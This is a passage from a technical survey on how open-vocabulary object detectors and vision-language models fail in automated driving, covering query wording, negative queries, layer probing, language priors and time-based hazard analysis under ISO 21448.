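If the query list is too short, engineers might lengthen it, for example by adding negative queries meant to match unlisted objects. If a region matches a negative query better than any real name, the detector rejects it as unknown. (SAM 3 was also trained with negative queries, but to teach the model when a named thing is absent.) Miller and colleagues tried meaningless strings such as "braxl", as well as random vectors that bypass the text encoder. They added these to whatever the detector already had, often a single "background" entry.

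| Detector | Added to the list | Precision at 95% recall | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | Nothing | 5.9% | 15,818 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 27.0% | 13,433 |
| ViLD | Nothing | 7.5% | 16,011 |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 2.7% | 15,772 |
| Detic | Nothing | 8.1% | 14,670 |
| Detic | 5 random vectors | 74.5% | 10,070 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 100.0% | 371 |

Detic reached perfect precision by rejecting nearly everything, including over 97% of the objects it had previously identified correctly. The random words helped OV-DETR, with a moderate loss of correct detections, and made ViLD worse. Miller and colleagues found no feature of the detectors' design or training that explained these differences. An engineer would therefore have to test negative queries on the detector being used and count the lost detections as well as the prevented errors.

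Adding real names to the query list seems more natural, since a mattress is no longer an open-set object once "mattress" is on the list. Miller and colleagues tested longer lists only on classifiers, which label a whole image without locating objects. They added nouns that were related to the existing classes, but not too closely, and the classifiers got worse both at naming listed things and at rejecting unlisted ones. An added name can match an unlisted object, but it can also be wrongly assigned to a listed one. *QueryAdapter* instead uses real names as negative classes, taken from the most common captions of objects in its training data.

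Aerial imagery, a very different setting, provides some evidence for detectors too. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on satellite and drone images with 86,558 labelled objects. Grounding DINO found 218 of these objects when given all 80 class names at once, and 3,409 when given only the classes present in each image, one at a time. Its F1 score rose from 0.5% to 7.4%.

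Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main bottleneck. But the shorter lists came from the ground-truth labels, which a detector in use would not have, and even with these lists Grounding DINO missed 96% of the objects. The view from above, which is rare in its training images, must account for much of the failure. The experiment does show that a long list can make a detector report fewer objects. If the car's engineers added 75 names to cover mattresses and ladders, they would have to check that the detector could still find tyres.

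They might instead try to describe everything else in one phrase, such as "object that is not a car". Detectors handle such negations badly. In *Mastering Negation* (2026), the most fully trained version of Grounding DINO scored 15.9 on descriptions of what something lacks, and special training raised the score to only 20.9.

### Tests on newer detectors

The seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier. Later tests cover newer models but measure somewhat different things, and some avoid the problem altogether. *OS-W2S* (2025), a paper on an automatic labelling engine for aerial images, tests detectors on a dataset called MI-OAD. Its vocabulary test gives the detector exactly the classes present in each image, which the paper describes as close to real use. This is easier than driving, where a car doesn't know in advance what is in front of it.

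Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, ran two tests that include absent classes. Grounding DINO's average precision was about 83 when they queried each class, by its standard name, only in images that contained it, and 59 when they queried all 30 classes in every image. In a smaller test on 100 images, they queried OWL-ViT only for absent classes, using several wordings for each. It returned at least one box with a score of 0.10 or more for 649 of 17,947 queries, or 3.6%. At that rate, the example car, with its 100 queries a second, would make three or four false reports every second. A higher threshold would reduce these but would also remove real detections.

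Choosing that threshold is still difficult with more recent models. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) used Grounding DINO to check whether named objects were in a set of images. The detector's scores varied with an object's size, how much of it was hidden and how prominent it was, so no single threshold reliably separated present objects from absent ones, and a vision-language model had to decide the doubtful cases. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) found that simple thresholds also fail in classifiers because some unknown things stay close to one listed class that is related in meaning.

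A vision-language model that answers in text needs no query list, but a safety check can introduce one. *CLOSE* (2026) describes a method that questions a model about each object as it writes a caption and acts on the answer. When the check covered only a benchmark's official word list, it removed every invented object on that list. The model then replaced some of them with words outside the list, and invented objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210 over 500 images. Checking a much larger vocabulary cut the total number of invented objects from 312 to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects.

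### One general query for every object

The car's engineers could also replace specific names with a general query such as "object" or "obstacle". A sufficiently general query covers every object, including a mattress. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested five general queries on four open-vocabulary detectors. They chose 179 images from LostAndFound, a dataset of unexpected objects on roads, each with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. The table shows how many of these objects each detector missed at a score threshold of 0.1.

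| Query | MDETR | OmDet | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 38 | 27 | 25 | 157 |
| "object . animal . person" | 19 | 15 | 12 | 95 |
| "object on the street" | 18 | 53 | 17 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 75 | 25 | 61 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 59 | 140 | 79 | 139 |

YOLO-World missed 46 objects when prompted with "object on the street" and 170 when prompted with "obstacle on the street", even though "obstacle" is the obvious word for an engineer planning an obstacle detector. OmDet, by contrast, missed about half as many with "obstacle" as with "object". The best wording can therefore differ between detectors, so replacing the model means testing the wording again.

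A badly worded query can make an open-vocabulary detector perform worse than a conventional closed-set one. Faster R-CNN, a closed-set detector, missed 142 objects, while the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO missed far fewer with a well-worded query.

A query that misses few objects can still produce many false positives. Grounding DINO missed only 17 objects with "object on the street" but produced 2,033 false positives, more than 11 per image. YOLO-World produced 197 with the same query and one with "obstacle on the street". Some of these may not be errors in practice, because a parked car is an object on a street and the dataset doesn't label every object in its images. A general query covers objects missing from a specific list because it matches almost everything, so the vehicle needs another way to decide what is in its path.

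### Painting unusual objects into street scenes

Mütze and colleagues also wanted to know which objects and scenes cause misses. Because real images allow little control over either, they used image generators to paint new objects into real street scenes, a technique called inpainting.

Each prompt for the first set of images combined up to four random nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, to describe a "hybrid" object. An oval patch of generated content replaced the real object in each of the 179 LostAndFound scenes, 20 times per scene. Discarding failed attempts by hand left 3,539 images. For the other set, ChatGPT suggested things that would be unusual in a street, such as a giraffe or a sofa. These were painted onto the road in front-camera images from NuImages, a driving dataset, giving 4,102 images.

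The same scenes repeatedly caused misses, whatever object they contained. Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the LostAndFound set with different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene. These counts correlated strongly between versions (0.90 to 0.96). Their correlations with the misses on the original photographs were lower but still considerable (0.44 to 0.61).

All the objects in a given scene had been in the same place, so Mütze and colleagues next varied the location. They made 2,000 copies of each of several selected scenes, placed an object at a random point on the road in each copy, and mapped where Grounding DINO failed. The misses formed clusters. Scenes where the model had found nearly everything at the original position had areas where it missed most objects, and difficult scenes had areas where it found them reliably. The clusters remained when every copy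 of a NuImages scene contained the same kind of object, a robot. They conclude that location matters more than what the object is.

The blind spots changed with the scene, the model and the query, so engineers can't map them once and reuse the map. Changing the query from "object" to "object on the street" may fix a miss in one part of the road and cause one elsewhere.

The results on generated objects call for caution because Grounding DINO may have found some of these objects by their sharp edges alone. When Mütze and colleagues put blank ovals on the road, it reported 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones as objects. It didn't react to every altered patch, though. In small checks, it found only 1 of 16 patches copied from the road surface and none of 21 patches from which the generator had removed the object.

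Some of the misses may be scoring errors. A generated object doesn't always fill its oval, so a correct box can overlap too little with the expected one to count as a detection. When Mütze and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.1, Grounding DINO's overall score for "object on the street" rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on the hybrid images, but only from 0.36 to 0.38 on the real ones.

The conclusion about location also depends on the queries being general. "Object on the street" describes a robot and a giraffe equally well, so it isn't surprising that the difference between them mattered little. The kind of object would probably matter more if the query list contained specific names, as the example car's does.

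### Different words for the same thing

The five street queries don't mean exactly the same thing. "Obstacle" is narrower than "object", so a detector's results for the two might justifiably differ. Thakur and Singhal tried to account for such differences by sorting queries into three groups. "Bike" and "a photo of a bicycle" are equivalent to "bicycle", "bicycle on the road" is conditional on what the image shows, and "vehicle" is broader. Only equivalent queries should always return the same objects.

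The study tested four detectors on 30 classes each from COCO and LVIS, using images that contained the class. The gap for each class is the average precision with the best equivalent wording minus the average precision with the worst. The first two columns of figures give the average gap. The last two compare the plain class name with the same name after "a photo of a".

| Detector | Gap on COCO | Gap on LVIS | Plain name, LVIS | "A photo of a ...", LVIS |
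|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 23.4 | 29.9 | 62.3 | 35.5 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.8 | 12.2 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| OWLv2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

Sensitivity to wording is evidently avoidable, since OWLv2 shows little of it on average, though it still had a gap of 20 points for traffic lights on COCO. Grounding DINO's gaps on COCO were 49 points for traffic lights, 47 for cars and 38 for people, the classes a vehicle most needs to detect.

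SAM 3 shows the most extreme effect of the photo phrase. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (Gah and Owusu, 2026) reports that SAM 3 returned nothing on every image tested when the query was "a photo of a" followed by a class name. The paper mentions this only briefly and attributes it to SAM 3's training on bare names. Adding the phrase is a long-standing habit from image classifiers, where it often helps, as it helped OWL-ViT here. An engineer could easily copy it from one system to another and end up with a detector that returns nothing.

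Average precision depends on the order of the scores rather than their size, so a wording that lowered all of them equally would not change it, but would still cause misses in a car that uses a fixed score threshold. Thakur and Singhal show a photograph in which OWL-ViT draws the same box around a man for the queries "person" and "human", with a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". A threshold of 0.10 would keep the first detection and discard the second.

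Detectors make other errors when queries are longer phrases. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) notes that detectors tend to overweight single nouns and neglect the relations between them, so robot developers must design queries by hand. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) found that a long description can produce false bounding boxes for its individual words. A query for "a cardboard box beside the kerb" may therefore return the kerb.

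One remedy is to query the detector with several wordings and combine the results. Thakur and Singhal tried four methods of combining them. Most improved on the average single wording for Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, but all four made OWLv2 worse on LVIS. The average wording is also a low standard. For every detector except OWL-ViT, the plain class name alone scored higher than any of the combinations on both datasets. It also needs only one pass through the detector, while four wordings need four. Using the plain class name works for "bicycle", but not for debris that has no obvious name.

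The wordings may not be as equivalent as the sorting suggests. Two people judged 313 of the phrases and agreed on the group for 70.6% of them, about the 70.7% expected by chance given how often each person chose each answer. When Thakur and Singhal kept only the phrases that both people called equivalent and natural, OWL-ViT's gap on COCO fell from 19.8 to 7.7 points, partly because fewer phrases leave less room for a gap. Grounding DINO's gap barely changed, from 23.4 to 22.4 points.

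### Where the query belongs in the causal chain

A bad query could seem to be an insufficient specification, insufficient performance or a triggering condition in the causal chain behind ISO 21448. The right category depends partly on what is wrong with the query and partly on who wrote it.

When a detector misses an object, such as a mattress, the cause can be classified by considering what a person with good eyesight would mark if given the same query and image. If the person would also leave the object out, the query describes the wrong things and the specification is insufficient. If they would mark it, the detector's performance is insufficient. Queries that are too narrow or depend on the wrong condition are therefore specification problems, while different results from equivalent wordings are a performance problem.

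The test doesn't work when people disagree about what a word covers. *DASH* (2025) reports that OWLv2, when asked for a "car", didn't count trucks or vans, and some people wouldn't count them either. The engineers have to decide whether "car" on their list was meant to include vans before anyone can say whether the detector failed. If they never decided, the specification has a gap.

The example car's query list has the same five names on every drive. Its lack of a name for mattresses is an insufficiency of specification. The list can't be the triggering condition because it isn't part of the scene and doesn't change with it.

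Suppose the engineers had used the single query "obstacle on the street" with YOLO-World. A person given this query would presumably have marked the objects in all 179 images, so the specification is adequate and the 170 misses are a performance insufficiency. Yet the easiest repair is to change one word of the query and leave the model unchanged. This is possible because the query both specifies what the detector should find and supplies the text vector with which the model computes its scores. In the second role, it resembles the score threshold, which engineers also choose and can also set badly.

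The specification should probably say "report every obstacle in the lane", with the model and its query treated as one component that must achieve this. Thakur and Singhal, who approach the question from testing, take a similar view and regard the choice of query as part of the system under evaluation. Changing a word on the list should then require the same tests as changing the model. One could argue instead that an engineer who writes an untested query into the design has specified the detector badly, which is defensible if the specification includes the exact words. But any badly chosen setting would then count as a specification error, and the distinction between specification errors and other errors would be of little use.

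A language model can also write the query list at run time, reading a description of the surroundings every few minutes and producing a new list. It might include "mattress" near a furniture shop but omit it on a motorway. The engineers then specify only the instructions for choosing the names. If they tell the model to "list five common road users", the instructions cause the omission, and the specification is insufficient. If they tell it to "list anything that could lie in the lane" and it still leaves out mattresses, the model's performance is insufficient, and the motorway is part of the triggering condition.

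The bad list is then an erroneous output of one component that becomes the input of the next, not an insufficiency or a triggering condition for the car as a whole. Similarly, in Laprie's chain, one system's failure can be a fault for another. The same holds for bad wording. If the language model passes "a photo of a tyre" to SAM 3, the two models are incompatible, even though a person would understand the phrase.

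This case is the hardest to test because the engineers can't try every list in advance. They could restrict the language model to names and wordings they have already tested with the detector. That would bring back a finite list, but they could examine its gaps. They could also limit the length of the query list, since 80 names caused problems for Grounding DINO in the aerial images.

**A user's request.** A warehouse worker tells a robot to "keep away from any human on the floor", and its detector responds to "person" but not to "human". The words come from outside the system, and the designers can't choose them any more than they can choose the weather. If the people giving orders count as part of the scenario, the request is a triggering condition. The insufficiency that it activates is the detector's sensitivity to wording, which is a matter of performance. If the designers never stated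 what kinds of request the robot must understand, there is an insufficiency of specification as well. (A careless or malicious request also raises questions of misuse and security, which have categories of their own.)

An object's name can be missing from an obstacle detector's query list because the designers let a request for a different task determine the list. If a worker asks a robot to fetch boxes, the robot is right to ignore a mattress when choosing what to fetch. But if its obstacle detector also looks only for boxes, the robot may drive into the mattress. This is an insufficiency of specification, and the worker couldn't be expected to prevent it by wording the request differently.

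| Who writes the query | It leaves out a relevant object | It is clear to a person but not to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, before release | Insufficient specification | Insufficient performance of the detector with its query |
| A language model, at run time | Insufficient performance of the language model, or insufficient specification if its instructions are at fault | Insufficient performance of the two models together |
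| A user | Insufficient specification, if the request also controls what the robot avoids | Triggering condition for the detector's sensitivity to wording |

The same word can therefore fall into different categories depending on who supplied it. Using "human" instead of "person" is a poor setting if an engineer wrote it and a triggering condition if a user said it, although the detector computes the same scores. An accident investigator couldn't tell the two apart from the image and the missed box, so the vehicle or robot would have to record the full query list and the source of each name with each detection.

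## Missed, misplaced and misdescribed objects, and their causes inside the model

A detector can also fail when the query words are right. Suppose a tyre lies in the example car's lane, "tyre" is on the query list, and the detector usually responds well to that name. It may still miss the tyre or put the box a metre too far to the left. Detectors made both errors long before they accepted text queries.

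Models that answer in sentences can also find the right object but describe it wrongly. If a model reports "two pedestrians on the left", the count is wrong if there are three, and the relation is wrong if they are on the right. If it reports that a truck is signalling left when the truck is signalling right, an attribute is wrong. Precision and recall for boxes don't measure these errors, but a car that plans from the description could pass the truck on the right when the truck is about to turn right.

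Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, propose measures for output in sentences. Their hallucination rate is the average share of object classes in a description that are absent from the scene. Their critical omission rate is the share of images in which the description leaves out at least one safety-critical class, such as pedestrians. A third measure counts how often a model gives the wrong answer when asked whether it is safe to proceed. The first two measures separate invented objects from omitted ones, which the combined rate of Mahawatta Dona and colleagues did not. But because the omission rate compares classes, it does not count an omission when a description mentions only one of three pedestrians. The measures detect wrong counts, attributes and relations only if these change the answer to the safety question.

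### Ten vision-language models and two conventional detectors

Missed objects and poor bounding boxes, the older kinds of error, are easier to measure. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares ten vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 with two closed-set detectors, the well-established YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. It tests them on PeSOTIF, a dataset of 1,126 road images meant to provoke the perception problems that ISO 21448 covers. Some show real rain, snow or glare, some have manually added degradations, and some contain unusual objects such as overturned trucks.

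Each language model received the image, with rulers drawn along its top and left edges, and a fixed prompt listing eleven classes, from cars to traffic cones. For every object, it had to return the class and the centre and size of its bounding box. It gave positions and sizes as fractions of the image, to two decimal places.

In the images with natural degradation, the best language models, such as Google's Gemini 3, had a recall more than 25% higher than YOLOv5's. Gemini 3 also slightly outdid RT-DETRv4. Doubao and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat YOLOv5 but not RT-DETRv4, so only a few language models had an advantage, and it was mostly over the older detector. They had no such advantage in the images with handmade degradation, where YOLOv5 had the highest average precision and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall.

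Gemini 3's boxes were slightly less exact than RT-DETRv4's. Gemini 3 had the highest average precision on the whole dataset at a required overlap of 0.5, but when Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over required overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95, it scored 0.407 and RT-DETRv4 scored 0.420. The answer format may account for some of this gap. Zhou and colleagues reduced most road images to a width of 800 pixels. At that width, a step of 0.01 is 8 pixels, so rounding can move the centre of a box by up to 4 pixels. For an object 20 pixels wide, that alone lowers the overlap to 0.67. Average precision also normally ranks a model's reports by confidence score, but the prompt did not ask for these scores, so the figures for the two kinds of model may not be strictly comparable.

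Zhou and colleagues suggest that the language models coped better with bad weather because they reason about the whole scene, but another of their experiments complicates that explanation. When they removed the rulers, Gemini 3's average precision at an overlap of 0.5 fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 led on every measure. A ruler mainly helps the model state where a pedestrian is, and can't reveal one in fog. Because a box with an overlap below 0.5 counts as a miss, many of the additional misses must have been objects that the model had responded to but placed badly.

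Zhou and colleagues also note that these models are generally too slow for real-time driving and recommend using them to check a conventional detector.

### Finding where the information is lost

A model that overlooks a pedestrian may have lost the information about the pedestrian in its vision encoder, adapter or language model. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tried to find the stage at which this happens.

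They first used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make images that differed in only one respect. The images showed the same road with and without a pedestrian, with zero to four traffic barrels, with a truck signalling left or right, and with a bicycle moving left or right. They placed the objects 5 to 50 metres away and made 500 images for each possible answer at each distance.

They then ran the images through six small models and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each layer they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes

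z = Wf + b

Here f is the vector of activations, and training sets the weights W and b. The probe's answer is the one with the highest value in z. The probe can compute little on its own, so if it answers correctly for images from a simulated town it wasn't trained on, the layer must contain the answer in an easily readable form.

Guessing succeeds more often on a yes/no question than on one with five possible counts. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore corrected the accuracy a for the accuracy c of guessing:

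a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A probe with 60% accuracy on the five counts scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On a yes/no question, it would need 75% accuracy to get the same score.

They call an error a perceptual failure if the probe fails at the model's last layer, and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeds there but the model still answers wrongly. The last layer is a sensible place to make this distinction because only one linear step separates it from the choice of the next word, so information that is not linearly readable there can't influence that choice.

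The probes detected the presence of a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less well at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covers 49 × 92 pixels of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, and a barrel only 34 × 43. The drop in detection at longer distances arose in the vision encoder, and the language model only partly made up for it. This is a serious weakness for driving, because a car at 90 km/h would have to start braking at about the distance where detection gets worse.

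The truck's indicators show how the stages depend on each other. To keep the data manageable, Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches, which discards their positions. Probes on these averages could barely detect in the encoder which indicator was on. At short distances, their corrected accuracy then rose from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, they found some of this information in the encoder. Evidently, the encoder had preserved the layout, and the language model, which also received the question, determined which indicator was on. At 20 metres or more, too little information remained for the language model to do this.

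Some models encoded the right information but failed to use it in their answers. With the truck 5 metres away, the probe on InternVL3.5's last layer was almost always right, while the model's own answers were close to chance. These cognitive failures were also relatively common when the models counted barrels or judged which way a bicycle was moving.

A probe might find a pattern that the model never uses. To test this, Theodoridis and colleagues added the direction a probe had learned to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The model's descriptions changed to match for presence, count and spatial relation, but not for orientation. In one case, the description no longer mentioned the person but stayed mostly the same otherwise. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres also correctly classified whether a pedestrian was present in 82% to 98% of 168 real photographs. The probes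 for spatial relation and orientation were not tested on real images. All six models had fewer than four billion parameters, a size chosen to suit the computers in vehicles, and larger models may behave differently.

As defined, "perceptual failure" also includes cases where information is lost after the vision encoder. In Ovis2.5, the encoder retained information about which way a nearby pedestrian was walking, but the language model didn't carry it to the last layer. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest a better vision encoder as a possible remedy for perceptual failures, but it would probably not help in this case. An engineer choosing a repair would need the probe results for each layer as well as the name of the failure.

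### Answers that do not need the image

A model can also answer from what is usually true. Asked whether the driver should slow down at a junction, it can say "yes" without using the image, and it will often be right. Researchers call such expectations language priors. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested for these priors by asking the same yes/no questions twice, once with the road image and once with a blank one. They compiled 26,788 question-answer pairs on 520 images and tested six open models with two to eight billion parameters.

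The models performed well even without images. They often gave confident driving advice without mentioning that the images were missing. The accuracy figures exclude answers other than yes or no, so a model got no credit for sensibly declining to answer.

Answers given with the image were biased too. On the questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both had an accuracy of 66.7%. PaliGemma was right on 67.8% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 65.8% of those whose answer was "no". SmolVLM was right on 43.8% and 85.8%, because it tended to answer "no" whatever the image showed. When asked whether there is a hazard ahead, a model with this bias will miss more than half of the hazards and still rank level with PaliGemma on accuracy.

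Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear-weather images. The models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases, which Gangisetty and colleagues interpret as weak use of the image. But a model is at fault for keeping its answer only if the added weather changes the right answer, and for some questions, such as those about traffic lights, it doesn't.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, provide evidence that models do use the image for some questions, because most models answered those questions less accurately when the image was degraded. They tested five models on images with added glare, fog, motion blur or smudges on the lens. This made little difference on questions from French driving theory tests, where Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.8% correctly with clean images and between 53.8%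 and 56.4% with degraded ones. On questions about the objects in nuScenes scenes, glare reduced its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, and three of the other four models also lost accuracy under most conditions.

How much a model relies on priors therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Someone who knows the traffic rules can often guess the answer to a theory question, but can't reliably guess how many cars are in a photograph without seeing it. Reliance on priors can also accompany either of the failures that Theodoridis and colleagues describe. A model may rely on priors because the information never reached its last layer, or the priors may outweigh information that did reach it.

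### Judging causes from text

Probes and blank images take effort, so some researchers have tried to infer the cause from the wrong answer alone. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, sorts errors mainly into three categories. In object blindness, the model fails to identify a prominent object. In semantic drift, it identifies the object but gets its colour, number, action or position wrong. In prior bias, it gives an answer plausible for such a scene, regardless of what the image shows.

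Erol compared a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on general photographs, not driving scenes. One task was to answer questions from the VQAv2 dataset, and the other was to write captions for COCO images. GPT-4o labelled 100 failures per model and task. Erol reports the main categories as percentages that exclude the last two rows below. Converted back into numbers of failures, they are:

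| Label from GPT-4o | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen2.5-VL, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen2.5-VL, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial or counting error | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o, the judge, received only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without the image. Suppose the question is "What is on the road?", the correct answer is "tyre" and the model outputs "car". The model may have misidentified the tyre as a car, or it may have output "car" because roads usually have cars on them. The text is the same in both cases, so the judge can't reliably distinguish object blindness from prior bias. Running the model again with a blank image would help, because if the answer is still "car", the photograph probably had little influence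 on it.

The labels also depend on the method used to assign them. Erol's simple rule-based program labelled every failed caption as object blindness, while GPT-4o labelled most of them as semantic drift. The definitions also overlap, since a wrong count fits both semantic drift and the category for spatial and counting errors. A caption counted as a failure if it shared no content word with the reference caption, so some of the failures may be accurate captions in different words.

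In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to set out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about road scenes, then sorted the flaws in what the models wrote into nine categories. Some categories, such as hallucination and the omission of a visual cue, describe what is wrong with the text, while others, such as "generalization deficit" and "modality imbalance", are explanations for the error. Overlooking an unfamiliar turn signal could therefore count as both an omission and a generalization deficit.

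This method works even for models whose activations only the company can inspect. But the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Labelling this reasoning is also difficult. Tang and colleagues trained a model to label it automatically, and its labels exactly matched the reference labels in 65% of cases. GPT-4.1, without special training, matched them in 48%.

### Symptom or cause

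Classifying errors by cause is useful because the same symptom can require different repairs. The table lists some reasons a vision-language model in the example car might fail to report a pedestrian, with a test and a possible repair for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model responded to the pedestrian but placed the box badly | Score the boxes again with a lower required overlap | Rulers on the image, or boxes from a separate detector |
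| The encoder lost the pedestrian | Probes fail throughout the encoder | A better encoder or a sharper image |
| The language model lost the information | Probes succeed in the encoder but fail at the last layer | Further training of the language model |
| The information reached the last layer, but the model answered wrongly | The probe succeeds at the last layer | Training that links visual features to words more closely |
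| The model expected an empty road | It gives the same answer to a blank image | Training on similar scenes with different answers |

Knowing the cause also helps to predict other errors. If the encoder loses pedestrians at 50 metres because they are small in the image, it will probably lose distant barrels too, and a camera with a longer focal length might help with both. It would not help with InternVL3.5's wrong answers about a truck 5 metres away. Some weaknesses cause no wrong answers in a test, so a record of errors would not include them. For example, a model that says "yes, slow down" even to a blank image may give the same answer to the real scene and be right. Tang and colleagues also found flawed reasoning behind some correct answers.

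The main argument for classifying failures by symptom is that anyone with labelled images can observe the symptoms. Probes need the model's activations, which companies such as Google and OpenAI do not provide for their closed models. An engineer using Gemini 3 could lower the required overlap or send a blank image, but couldn't run the tests in the middle three rows of the table. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for probes. In Erol's test, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence averaged 0.999 across the 2,000 questions, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct.

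The cause also makes no difference to what the car does next. In every row of the table, the car has no usable report of the pedestrian and drives on. Theodoridis and colleagues themselves don't expect perceptual and cognitive failures to affect driving differently. Whatever went wrong inside the model, someone assessing the danger therefore needs to know that it missed a pedestrian, how far away the pedestrian was and how long the miss lasted.

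The two arguments concern different tasks. A single list of categories serves neither task well when it mixes symptoms with causes, as the nine categories of Tang and colleagues do. In the causal chain behind ISO 21448, the symptom is the erroneous output, and the cause belongs to the functional insufficiency that produced it. An engineer can record the symptom for every error and every model. The engineer should record the cause in a separate entry, with the test that supports it, and leave that entry empty if nobody has run a test. "Prior bias" would then mean that the model gave the same answer without the image, rather than that another language model rated the answer plausible.

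## When a detection error becomes a hazard

Missing an object in a single frame seldom matters, but missing it in many consecutive frames can lead to a crash. Safety engineers therefore also classify errors by their effect on the whole vehicle. That effect depends on how long the errors last, how large they are, and what else is on the road.

### How many frames the car can afford to lose

Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary car in its lane, and its detector now processes 10 frames a second. If it brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

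v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33 m

If the stationary car comes into view at 80 m, the example car can travel another 47 m before it must start braking. That takes 2.3 seconds, during which the detector processes about 23 frames. If the example car reacts to a single detection, one correct detection in any of those frames is enough for it to brake in time.

Suppose the detector misses the stationary car in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of 23 misses in a row is then 0.1²³, so this would never happen in practice. But real misses are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose a low sun hides the stationary car for the whole of one approach in a thousand. The average miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.09%, too small a change for any benchmark to reveal, yet the moving car now crashes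 about once in a thousand approaches. Mütze and colleagues found that an open-vocabulary detector's misses cluster in certain scenes and parts of the road. They tested single images, not video, but the clusters suggest that such runs of misses do occur.

A delay of a few frames can also make a crash much more severe. If the detector finds the stationary car after 2.5 seconds, 30 m remain and the collision happens at about 6 m/s. After 3 seconds, 20 m remain and the impact speed is about 13 m/s. Harder braking can offset some of the delay. At 8 m/s², the moving car needs only 25 m to stop, so it could start braking four frames later.

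### Working backwards from the vehicle to the detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed this kind of reasoning into an error model called STEAM and an analysis method called MoSAFE. STEAM adds time to the causal chain behind ISO 21448. An error sequence is the series of errors a component makes over time, and it is hazardous if it leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences by duration and size, for example "at least 24 missed detections within 56 frames". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, for example "no braking for at least two seconds in total".

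A sequence of errors in one component can cause a sequence of errors in the next. For example, repeated missed detections may make the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, lose an object. The software that predicts other road users' movements then leaves that object out. Prediction has no ground truth because several futures may be possible, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima count it as an error when the software rules out a plausible future.

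MoSAFE starts with the vehicle. Engineers first identify behaviour that would be dangerous, using guide words such as "no" and "less", and calculate how much of it the situation allows. In the paper's main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead and should stop 5 m behind it. At a distance d and speed v, it applies the braking

a = v² / (2(d − 5))

which comes to a gentle 1 m/s² if nothing goes wrong. If something interrupts the braking, the car gets closer at a higher speed and must brake harder afterwards, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². The table shows the worst result for each total length of interruption. The severity classes come from ISO 26262 and run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

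| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These are worst cases because the timing of an interruption also matters. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and so did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state, without including the proof, that a single interruption can always replace several and do more damage. A limit on the total duration therefore covers every arrangement of interruptions.

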